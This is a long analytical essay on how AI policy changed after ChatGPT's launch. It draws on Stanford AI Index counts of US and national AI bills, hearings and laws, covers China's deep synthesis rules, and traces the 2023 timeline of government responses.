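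Deepfakes did lead to laws. California and Texas passed laws against deceptive political deepfakes in 2019 (neither is on Jacobson and colleagues' list), and in December 2020 Congress ordered research into detecting synthetic media. A politician can watch a fake video in seconds and easily imagine being its next victim, whereas understanding why GPT-3 mattered took access, some skill and a willingness to extrapolate.

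This comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that capability has little effect on policy when few outsiders can see it. GPT-2 tended to lose coherence after a few paragraphs, and GPT-3 often needed careful prompting, so both were less capable than ChatGPT as well as less visible. GPT-3 also came out in the first months of the pandemic, when governments had little attention to spare. And some of the public did encounter these models. AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-2 to make up stories with its players, attracted more than a million people, though this may not have mattered much to policy if few of them were officials and all of them saw it as a game.

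### China's rules on synthetic media

Chinese regulators also reacted to fake video, and their rules eventually covered chatbots. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) starts in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one famous actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread immediately, and its maker apologised and took it down within two days. By April, a subcommittee of China's legislature had proposed banning the use of information technology to fake a person's likeness.

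That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. In November the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued rules that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao, and notes that their scope was vague.

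Slower work was going on at the same time. In early 2019 the CAC had asked an industry alliance to form a technical committee on AI and online content, which later collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee included deepfakes on a long list of subjects needing new rules by 2025. The CAC consulted academics, think tanks and companies, including Tencent, which promoted "deep synthesis" as a less alarming term than "deepfakes". The CAC adopted the term and widened the scope of the rules to match.

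The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on deep synthesis on 28 January 2022, and an English translation, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), appeared a week later. According to the final text, the CAC's *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022), the regulator adopted the rules on 3 November 2022 and issued them on 25 November, to take effect on 10 January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, after the CAC had adopted the rules but possibly before the public could read them: Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023) gives 11 December as the date when the CAC put them on its website.

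The rules applied to AI-written text as well as fake video, and even named question-and-answer dialogue as an example. Providers had to:

- put a digital watermark in all generated content, and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public
- check what users asked for and what the system produced
- make users register under their real names
- prevent the production and spread of fake news
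- register algorithms that could influence public opinion, and assess their security.

The rules also forbade anyone to remove or hide the labels, according to the English text in CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights.

On paper, China had regulated chatbots before most people had heard of them, but within months the CAC decided it needed more rules. Sheehan explained in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that officials had designed the existing rules with deepfakes in mind. A label helps viewers of a fake video, but it does less to address the problems of a general-purpose system that writes text. The rules also applied only to services provided over the internet.

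On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that covered almost the same systems. They would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could meet, because language models sometimes produce false statements. Chinese companies and scholars argued over the draft, and the final version, in force from 15 August 2023, was much less strict.

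Sheehan attributes the 2023 draft to ChatGPT's leap in performance and the public interest that followed. This is probably one of the clearest cases of a capability jump leading to binding rules. The CAC took more than three years to get from the Zao app to its deep synthesis rules, but less than five months to get from ChatGPT to a new draft, partly because its earlier work had given it a registry it could reuse and experts it had already consulted.

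ChatGPT made China's 2022 deep synthesis rules inadequate on their own, but regulators kept building on them. In March 2025 Chinese regulators issued detailed requirements for labelling AI-generated content, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the deep synthesis rules among its legal foundations. The argument published by Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT made the 2022 rules obsolete therefore goes too far.

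### What was ready by November 2022

Governments did more about AI before ChatGPT than they sometimes get credit for. NIST published its AI risk framework in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, but Congress had ordered the work two years earlier. The EU already had a 2021 draft of its AI Act to amend, and several US states had set up task forces. By Stanford's count, the number of AI laws that countries passed each year reached a peak in 2022.

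Binding limits on the companies building AI were much rarer. No US federal law specified what developers had to check before releasing a powerful model, and state laws dealt with particular uses. China's rules covered general-purpose chatbots largely because officials had defined synthetic media broadly. This evidence suggests that several years of rising capability can lead governments to produce strategies, drafts and narrow rules, but rarely broad restrictions. The chip controls show that exceptions are possible when officials see a threat from a rival state.

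The years before ChatGPT did not automatically produce expertise either. According to LexisNexis, Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, said in early 2023 that most colleagues "do not even know what AI is". Chinese officials had been no better prepared. Sheehan reports that when CAC staff first met companies to discuss their entries in the algorithm registry, the staff understood so little of the technical detail that the companies had to explain it in metaphors. But the registry required those officials to keep holding such meetings, which gave them a reason to learn that most members of Congress lacked.

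## How much did AI policy activity change after ChatGPT?

The change depended on the kind of activity. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose sevenfold in 2023, and the number of AI bills in Congress roughly doubled. American states and federal agencies also made many more binding rules, but most of that increase came in 2024. National parliaments passed fewer AI laws in 2023 than in 2022.

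Most of the available counts come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings of Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 171 AI bills in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024. Stanford HAI often revises its methods, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* had counted 181 bills for 2023. The table therefore keeps counts with different definitions in separate rows. A dash means Stanford HAI published no figure.

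| Level | What Stanford counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Source and edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Attention | Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in 80 national legislatures | 1,247 | 2,175 | – | – | Stanford HAI, 2024 |
| Attention | Legislative sessions with at least one mention, in 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
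| Proposals | AI bills in the US Congress | 88 | 181 | – | – | Stanford HAI, 2024 |
| Proposals | AI bills in the US Congress, revised | – | 171 | 221 | – | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| Binding rules | AI laws that US states enacted | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | Stanford HAI, 2025; Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Binding rules | US federal rules and executive orders containing "artificial intelligence" | 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 | Stanford HAI, 2024; Stanford HAI, 2026 |
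| Binding rules | National AI laws in 130 countries and territories | 39 | 28 | – | – | Stanford HAI, 2024 |
| Binding rules | National AI laws in 116 countries and territories | – | 30 | 40 | – | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| Binding rules | National AI laws in the G20 countries | – | – | – | 11 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |

The latest edition stops at the end of 2025. Our World in Data republishes the national figures in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) and expects to update them next in April 2027, so comparable counts for 2026 are some months away.

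Stanford HAI reports that members of Congress introduced almost three times as many AI bills in 2024 as in 2022. These years make the fairest comparison because both were the second year of a two-year Congress, and members tend to introduce more bills in first years, such as 2023. Only one federal AI bill became law in 2023, and only four did in 2024.

Members of Congress also mentioned AI more often in committee reports, which they use to explain bills and investigations. These reports contained 136 mentions in the Congress of 2023–24, up 84% from the previous one. Only 48 of those came in 2023, so mentions were still increasing in the second year after ChatGPT.

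### Was attention already rising?

Witness numbers were growing before ChatGPT, so the later figures need comparing with where that growth was heading. There were 5 witnesses in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The average yearly growth over those five years was

(18 ÷ 5)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

If growth had continued at that rate, there would have been about 23 witnesses in 2023 and 39 in 2025. There were actually 131 in 2023 (5.6 times as many) and 102 in 2025 (2.6 times as many).

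A trend through two points is weak evidence, because a small change at either end can alter it greatly. If one witness had appeared in 2017 instead of five, growth to 2022 would have been 78% a year, and the projection for 2025 would be 102, which equals the actual number and leaves no apparent effect that year. The excess in 2023 is much more secure, since even this steeper trend gives only 32 witnesses for that year.

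The number of witnesses probably didn't grow steadily between 2017 and 2022 either. Stanford HAI doesn't label most of the years in between, but it reports that 26% of witnesses in the 2017–18 Congress came from academia, 13% from industry, 35% from government and 26% from elsewhere. The smallest total that gives those percentages is 23. Since 5 witnesses testified in 2017, at least 18 must have testified in 2018, as many as in 2022. Measured from 2018, there was no upward trend before ChatGPT.

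| Starting point of the trend | Growth per year to 2022 | Projected for 2023 | Projected for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 witnesses in 2017 | 29% | 23 | 39 |
| 1 witness in 2017 (hypothetical) | 78% | 32 | 102 |
| 18 witnesses in 2018 (the minimum) | 0% | 18 | 18 |
| Actual number of witnesses | – | 131 | 102 |

The political calendar may explain a little of the jump. Members of Congress spent part of 2022 campaigning, and a new majority took over the House of Representatives in January 2023 and appointed new committee chairs. But neither event was unusual enough to account for a sevenfold rise.

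Congress may also be an extreme case. In the 80 legislatures that Stanford HAI tracked for its 2024 edition, mentions of AI rose almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023. That implies about 225 mentions in 2016 and growth of roughly a third each year up to 2022. At that rate, there would have been about 1,660 mentions in 2023, but there were 2,175, some 30% more. Mentions were already rising quickly, and 2023 brought a clear but moderate acceleration. Judging from US hearings alone would greatly overestimate how much ChatGPT changed legislators' attention to AI elsewhere.

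US federal regulation followed a different pattern, with no growth just before ChatGPT and a rise afterwards. Agencies and presidents issued 16 AI-related rules and orders in 2020, 12 in 2021, 16 in 2022, 25 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

### Why did national laws fall in 2023?

ChatGPT prompted hearings faster than it prompted laws. National parliaments passed 28 AI laws in 2023, down from 39 the year before. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index sorts the laws in ways that help explain the drop. It also lists national AI strategies, which are government plans for developing and using AI and are usually not binding.

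| Year | National AI laws | Laws with more than a passing mention of AI | Laws restricting AI | New national AI strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 2017 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 2018 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2019 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| 2020 | 26 | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| 2021 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 2022 | 39 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| 2023 | 28 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Almost all of the fall was in laws that mention AI only in passing. One of Stanford's examples is a US spending act that encouraged agencies to consider training workers in fields such as energy, cybersecurity and AI. The number of such laws fell from 18 in 2022 to 8 in 2023, while the number of more substantial laws went from 21 to 20. That second number had levelled off by 2021, so the 2022 peak came mostly from passing mentions.

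The number of laws restricting AI rose by one each year from 2020 to 2023. The number promoting AI fell from 17 to 13 in 2023. Stanford HAI puts some laws in both groups. These numbers are small enough that a few bills reaching a vote in December rather than January could change them. Even so, they show no sign of a rush to restrict AI in the first year after ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may have changed what politicians talked about more than what they enacted. In Congress, for example, members introduced hundreds of bills and passed five in two years. Another possible explanation is that laws take longer. Most of the laws that parliaments passed in 2023 must have started as proposals before ChatGPT, so that year is too early to judge. The increase from 30 national laws in 2023 to 40 in 2024 fits this second explanation, as does the increase from 49 to 131 in American states. But Stanford didn't publish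 the same breakdown for 2024, so some of the additional national laws may again have mentioned AI only in passing.

If the lag were two or three years, the number of national AI laws passed should have kept rising in 2025. The only count for that year covers the G20 countries, which passed 11. Stanford HAI's country totals add up to 96 laws since 2017, or between 10 and 11 a year, so 2025 was about average. This is some evidence against the lag explanation, although the G20 excludes most of the countries in the earlier counts.

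The national figures also leave out some of the most important rules. They cover only laws that national legislatures passed, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), so they exclude the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, and the rules that China's internet regulator issued in 2023. EU members may have passed fewer laws of their own because the EU was already writing one. Ireland's parliament had 659 AI mentions between 2016 and 2024, the third-highest number, but Ireland isn't among the fifteen places with the most AI laws.

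On balance, the evidence suggests a delayed response in US states and federal agencies, where the largest increase came in the second year. In Congress, it fits the claim that discussion increased more than lawmaking. The counts for national parliaments as a group are too poor to show which explanation fits better.

The same table contains some of the best evidence for the elapsed-time view. National AI laws rose from 1 to 39 a year, and new strategies peaked in 2019, without ChatGPT's influence. Some of this activity may have been a delayed response to earlier shocks such as AlphaGo.

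### Before-and-after studies

Four studies compare what people said or thought about AI before and after ChatGPT's release. They measure attention and opinion more directly than a count of bills does, but none measures binding rules.

The broadest study, *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025), used automated text analysis and close reading to examine transcripts of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Their priorities continued to differ, with US politicians focusing on defence, Singaporean politicians on innovation and workforce skills, and EU politicians on ethical governance. Swiss politicians talked about AI less, and mostly about regulating it.

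The four legislatures have little in common, so a local cause, such as an American election, could not easily have produced a surge in all of them at once. This suggests an international cause, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. But other AI products and expert warnings also crossed borders in 2023, and comparing countries that all experienced the same events can't separate ChatGPT's effect from theirs.

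Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the stories told about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, including who appeared as heroes and who stood to benefit. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, reports that these stories stayed largely the same despite ChatGPT. Throughout the period, the documents presented AI as something governments could control through coordinated rules. This is compatible with the surge in discussion that Suter and colleagues found. Members of Parliament had been working on the AI Act since 2021, so they already had a way of talking about AI and could use it more often after ChatGPT.

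In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 for articles mentioning AI. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. Three researchers split these up and classified each article's main argument as concerning a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, mostly because of pieces on short-term risks such as bias and misinformation. Over the whole period, 31 articles dealt with short-term risks and 11 with long-term ones.

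Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14. None of the politicians' articles focused on long-term risk, and nine made no argument about risk. The study is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT changed public debate than that it changed politicians' priorities. It also stops eleven months after the release, too early to show whether interest faded.

The survey in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* comes closest to measuring policymakers' own opinions. The share of county, town and city officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support grew most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. The overall increase remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for respondents' party, age, education and other characteristics. The share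 of officials who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

Support for particular policies, such as a tax on robots or stricter competition law, showed no significant change. But the survey was much less able to detect changes in these answers than in answers to the general question, and it could have missed moderate ones. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so around 170 people answered each one in each year, compared with more than 500 for the general question. The researchers also used stricter statistical tests because they were running so many. The results therefore don't establish that ChatGPT made officials want regulation without changing their minds about what kind.

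The two survey waves had different respondents, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds. More than half of the officials didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, even though most favoured regulating it.

### Problems with the counts

Most of Stanford's figures depend on searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which can pick up documents that have little to do with AI. In the Swedish study, 77% of the articles that matched its search terms were not really about AI. Similarly, the AI laws counted in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition include a $1.26 billion Massachusetts act on government computing, of which $25 million was for AI, and a New York act about social media companies' terms of service.

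Keyword counts can also understate AI policy activity. Congress often puts many AI provisions into one annual defence act, which counts as a single law. And a law on "automated decision systems" may greatly affect AI companies without using the phrase "artificial intelligence".

These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but ChatGPT probably changed the words legislators used. A bill that would have referred to "algorithms" in 2021 might refer to "artificial intelligence" in 2024, because voters and journalists now recognise the term. Some of the growth could therefore come from relabelling. Researchers could check this by having people read a sample of bills from each year, as the Swedish team did with newspaper articles.

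Changes between editions cause larger errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 37 national laws in 2022, across 127 countries. The next edition gave 39, and the one after that implies more than 40, since it calls 2024's total of 40 the second-highest after 2022. Other revisions were much bigger:

- Britain had 1,490 mentions of AI from 2016 to 2023 in the 2024 edition, but only 710 from 2016 to 2024 in the next. Stanford had started to count each legislative session once, however often speakers mentioned AI in it.
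- Russia went from 20 national laws up to 2024 to 5 up to 2025. For the later count Stanford had switched to data from another organisation, Digital Policy Alert.
- The US total fell from 27 national laws to 25 after the same switch, despite covering an additional year.

The counts of 40 laws in 2024 and 11 in 2025 are not comparable, and lawmaking did not collapse between those years. The 2025 figure covers only the G20 and comes from a search that also uses terms such as "machine learning", with AI-based analysis and manual checks of the results.

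Two teams' counts for the same legislatures can differ just as much. Jacobson and colleagues' narrower list has 19 state AI measures from 2019 to 2022. Subtracting later years from Stanford's state totals leaves 58 for 2016 to 2022 in the 2024 edition and 85 in the 2025 edition. Nearly all sources show a rise after 2022, but from different starting levels, so any claim that lawmaking "tripled" or "quadrupled" depends heavily on the definition used.

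A deeper problem is the lack of a comparison group. Ideally, researchers would compare governments exposed to ChatGPT with similar ones that weren't, but it became world news within weeks, and even officials in countries where OpenAI didn't offer it could read about it. Researchers could partly make up for this by comparing AI with other emerging technologies in the same legislatures. If mentions of quantum computing and gene editing had also jumped in 2023, a general surge of interest in technology would be a likelier explanation than ChatGPT. Neither the Swedish study nor the survey of local officials includes such a comparison.

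### One shock, wider use or imitation?

The increases in 2024 and 2025 could be late effects of ChatGPT or have other causes. A single shock should produce a burst of attention that later fades, with laws arriving after a delay. The US figures partly fit this pattern. The number of congressional witnesses fell by 22% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of state laws tripled. Growth in state laws also slowed, from 167% in 2024 to 15% in 2025.

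That last increase may not reflect growing activity. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had little opportunity to enact AI laws in 2024. In 2025 these four states enacted 31, according to a comparison of the state totals in Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 editions. Without them, the total for 2025 is about 119, which is lower than the 131 of 2024. State lawmaking may therefore have peaked in 2024, as one would expect if states were responding to a single shock. Some of the fall could come from a change in counting, though, because the 2025 edition also drew on a separate list of AI laws that didn't need to contain the phrase.

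Congressional attention has not faded much. Congress still heard from more than five times as many witnesses in 2025 as in 2022. Worldwide, the number of legislative sessions that mentioned AI rose by 21% in 2024. Companies also kept releasing more capable models during these years, so governments were never responding to ChatGPT alone.

The number of US agencies issuing AI-related rules rose from 17 in 2022 to 21 in 2023 and 42 in 2024. Wider use of AI would explain the increase. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the most rules in 2024, with 14, which makes sense if hospitals and insurers were adopting the technology. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also told many agencies to act on AI, which would produce much the same pattern.

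The total for 2025 was nearly identical, but the policies behind it changed greatly. The White House and its offices issued 28 of that year's 58 rules and orders. In one, President Trump replaced Biden's order and told agencies to withdraw actions that conflicted with the new policy. In another, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A change of president explains this shift more easily than the spread of AI through the economy does.

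The third possibility is that states copied one another. By Stanford's counts, 31 states had enacted at least one AI law by the end of 2023, 43 by the end of 2024 and 48 by the end of 2025, although the 2025 edition's wider search accounts for some of the increase from 2023 to 2024. Copying by states new to AI legislation can't have produced most of the recent laws, because the five states that joined the list in 2025 enacted only 17 of that year's 150.

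States with earlier AI laws could still have been copying each other on particular subjects. Election deepfakes are the best example in Stanford's data. Five states had laws against them before 2024, and another 12 or 15 passed them that year (the chapter's summary and main text give different counts). So many similar laws in one year suggest copying, but 2024 was also a presidential election year, which gave every legislature the same reason to act. Comparing the wording of the bills would help separate the two explanations, because states that copy a law often keep its definitions and even its mistakes.

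## Was it ChatGPT's capability that moved policymakers, or its visibility?

The timing of the surge in policy activity suggests that ChatGPT prompted it, but doesn't show why. ChatGPT was better at conversation than earlier language models, but the larger change by far was how much easier it was for the public to try.

### What was new in the product

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. According to OpenAI's launch post, the model first learned from sample conversations written by people playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies. It then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that scored well. OpenAI had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT, a model that follows written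 instructions, and ChatGPT mainly added dialogue.

Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability between ChatGPT and the models before it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

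Those remarks slightly understate the improvement. OpenAI gave developers a better GPT-3.5 model only two days before it launched ChatGPT, so the models they had used for most of 2022 were weaker. The dialogue training also made ChatGPT better at working out what someone wanted, which users would notice even if it didn't show up in benchmark scores. Still, a specialist who had followed OpenAI's models through 2022 would have learned fairly little from ChatGPT about what AI could do.

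Most other people had never used such a model. OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 mainly to software developers, who paid by the amount of text and needed some skill at phrasing requests. ChatGPT required only a free account, and anyone who got a poor answer could ask again in ordinary words. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The estimate came from web-traffic data and could be far off, but even half as many users would have been a very large audience for a language model.

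OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. According to Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, early testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, and the company tried building specialised chatbots for professionals before releasing ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had expected about a tenth of the hype. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, less than a tenth of the real number, according to an *Atlantic* article that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted.

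Rauchfleisch and colleagues instead describe the launch as a carefully staged media event. The account from ChatGPT's makers is more convincing about the scale of the response, because the employees placed their bets before anyone knew the result. But OpenAI chose to put a free demonstration on the web, and it was raising a large round of investment at the time, which the company told Kahn was a coincidence. It seems to have wanted an audience without expecting one big enough to cause a political reaction.

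### Capability without access, and access without capability

Two other systems from 2022 help separate capability from visibility. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public that August. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the same month but limited access to staff and selected testers while it worked on safety.

| System | Conversation and reasoning | Who could try it | Policy response |
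|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models for developers, 2022 | Close to ChatGPT's | Mostly software developers | Hardly any |
| BlenderBot 3, from August 2022 | Much weaker than ChatGPT's | Adults in the US, free, on a chat page | Hardly any |
| GPT-4, August 2022 to January 2023 | Much stronger than ChatGPT's | OpenAI staff and selected testers | Hardly any |
| ChatGPT, from November 2022 | Good | People in most countries, free, on a chat page | Hearings, bills and summits |

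Neither capability nor access seems to have been enough by itself, though the comparison is rough. BlenderBot 3 had less than four months to provoke a response before ChatGPT overshadowed it, and GPT-4's row is nearly true by definition, since officials can't react to a model they don't know about.

Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were public by the autumn of 2022, and their pictures were at least as striking as ChatGPT's prose, but they caused much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that this was because more jobs involve writing than making images, because people find AI-written text harder to recognise, and because Microsoft's backing made ChatGPT look important. The point about jobs is persuasive, but Microsoft's backing can't explain the first weeks, because the company announced its expanded investment only in late January 2023, when ChatGPT was already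 famous. A visible capability probably also has to matter to many people's work before politicians hear about it.

### How the launch became news

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

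The coverage also expressed more worry. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from specific worries such as fraud, but vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled. Political leaders and executives appeared more often too.

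Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused all this. Their six-month window after the launch also includes the release of GPT-4 and most of the expert warnings of 2023. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles predate the launch, which looks suspiciously low. But the number of articles began rising around the end of November 2022, months before the best-known warnings, so those warnings can't have started the rise.

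Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied the first two months of Twitter discussion about ChatGPT, using 3.8 million tweets from 1.6 million users. Programmers and others with technical jobs tended to join early and to like ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A politician following it would have seen opinion turning against ChatGPT even if few people had changed their minds. The study didn't measure what politicians did, and Twitter users don't represent voters well.

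Technology companies could also use the attention. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event that helped the largest firms gain power over policy. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three and argue that the big firms are active in all four. In a 2026 follow-up, they call such firms "super policy entrepreneurs". NUS, the Singapore university where Taeihagh works, describes this as the power to influence how officials see a problem, which solutions look practical and which technologies are available. This is more a theory of how the firms influence policy than a measurement of their influence, but it fits several events of 2023.

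### January to July 2023

The new Congress's first measure on AI was partly a demonstration of ChatGPT. On 26 January, Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, introduced a resolution urging Congress to focus on AI. ChatGPT wrote the text from a two-sentence prompt, according to his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Earlier that week, Lieu had called for AI regulation in the *New York Times*, arguing that AI could greatly improve society or damage it, depending on whether anyone controlled it.

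Not every early bill was about chatbots. In February members introduced one requiring the State Department to report on technology sharing, including AI, under the defence pact with Australia and Britain. The House passed it in March by 393 votes to 4, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023).

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. It scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%, so it was a much bigger jump in capability than ChatGPT had been. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused,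 but no government did.

Italy's data protection authority did act that month, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Both complaints concerned a product already in use and would have applied to a much less capable chatbot.

On 11 April the US Commerce Department asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Alan Davidson, the official in charge, said AI could bring great benefits only if people dealt with its potential harms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer leads legislative effort to regulate AI*. Two days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a plan for AI legislation. Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence* says he acted because AI was among the fastest-moving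 and most consequential industries in the world. Schumer also called China's draft rules on generative AI, released that week, a "wake-up call", according to PYMNTS's *Schumer Unveils Regulatory Framework for American AI Leadership*.

May was the busiest month:

- On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, had left Google to speak freely about its dangers. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did.
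- On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Harris told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe. President Biden, who had tried ChatGPT, joined briefly.
- On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee and recommended licences for the most powerful models. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake.
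- On 20 May the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed to begin talks on generative AI, which they described as increasingly prominent across countries and sectors. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix*, includes these talks among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI.
- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

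Altman's hearing began what Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) calls an "education sprint". By early August Congress had held eight more hearings and three Senate briefings, with almost 50 speakers since May. On 21 June Schumer presented five principles for legislation after talking to at least 100 developers, executives, scientists and advocates. Jalonick's *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'* (2023) reports that he used that phrase for the growth of AI tools and admitted that Congress was in many ways starting from scratch.

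On 21 July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Biden said the companies had a duty to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it. None of the American steps in these seven months placed a new legal duty on AI developers.

### The product, the public or the experts?

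Some officials clearly reacted to ChatGPT itself. Lieu's resolution made its point only because colleagues could see what the chatbot had written. The evening before the Senate hearing, Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members over dinner. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording in which an AI imitation of his voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written. Italy's order also responded directly to the product. But Senate leaders did not act until four and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. Even allowing for the change of Congress in January, that delay suggests that trying the product may not have been enough to prompt action.

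Pressure from the media and the public explains that delay better. A Pew survey found that only 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March, so most voters who knew of it must have heard about it from others. News coverage rose before any of the government steps listed here, as it would have if it helped cause them. Political Wire's *Schumer Lays Groundwork for AI Regulation* (2023) quotes a report that generative AI had alarmed both lawmakers and the wider public. The G7 leaders' emphasis on prominence also fits this explanation. There is still no direct evidence here, such as records of letters and calls to members of Congress, that voters were asking them to act.

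The public expert warnings came too late to explain the start of the response. According to the April announcement, Schumer had been circulating a framework "for months", so the work probably began before the pause letter and GPT-4. He was consulting AI experts during those months, so private warnings could still have played a part.

Experts did influence what governments asked for. Many of the July commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. Someone worried only about ChatGPT's effect on homework would have had no reason to set that threshold. But the experts' influence was uneven. Schumer's principles covered jobs, national security, misinformation, bias and American leadership in technology. None was specifically about extinction, though the speech introducing them mentioned protecting "all of humanity".

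These explanations overlap because many people appear in more than one. Altman sold the product, testified as an expert and proposed licensing as a solution, much as Khanal and colleagues would predict. In September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included licensing in their own framework. Hinton changed his mind because of a gain in capability, after a Google language model struck him by explaining why a joke was funny. But journalists wrote about his resignation partly because ChatGPT had helped make chatbots familiar to their readers.

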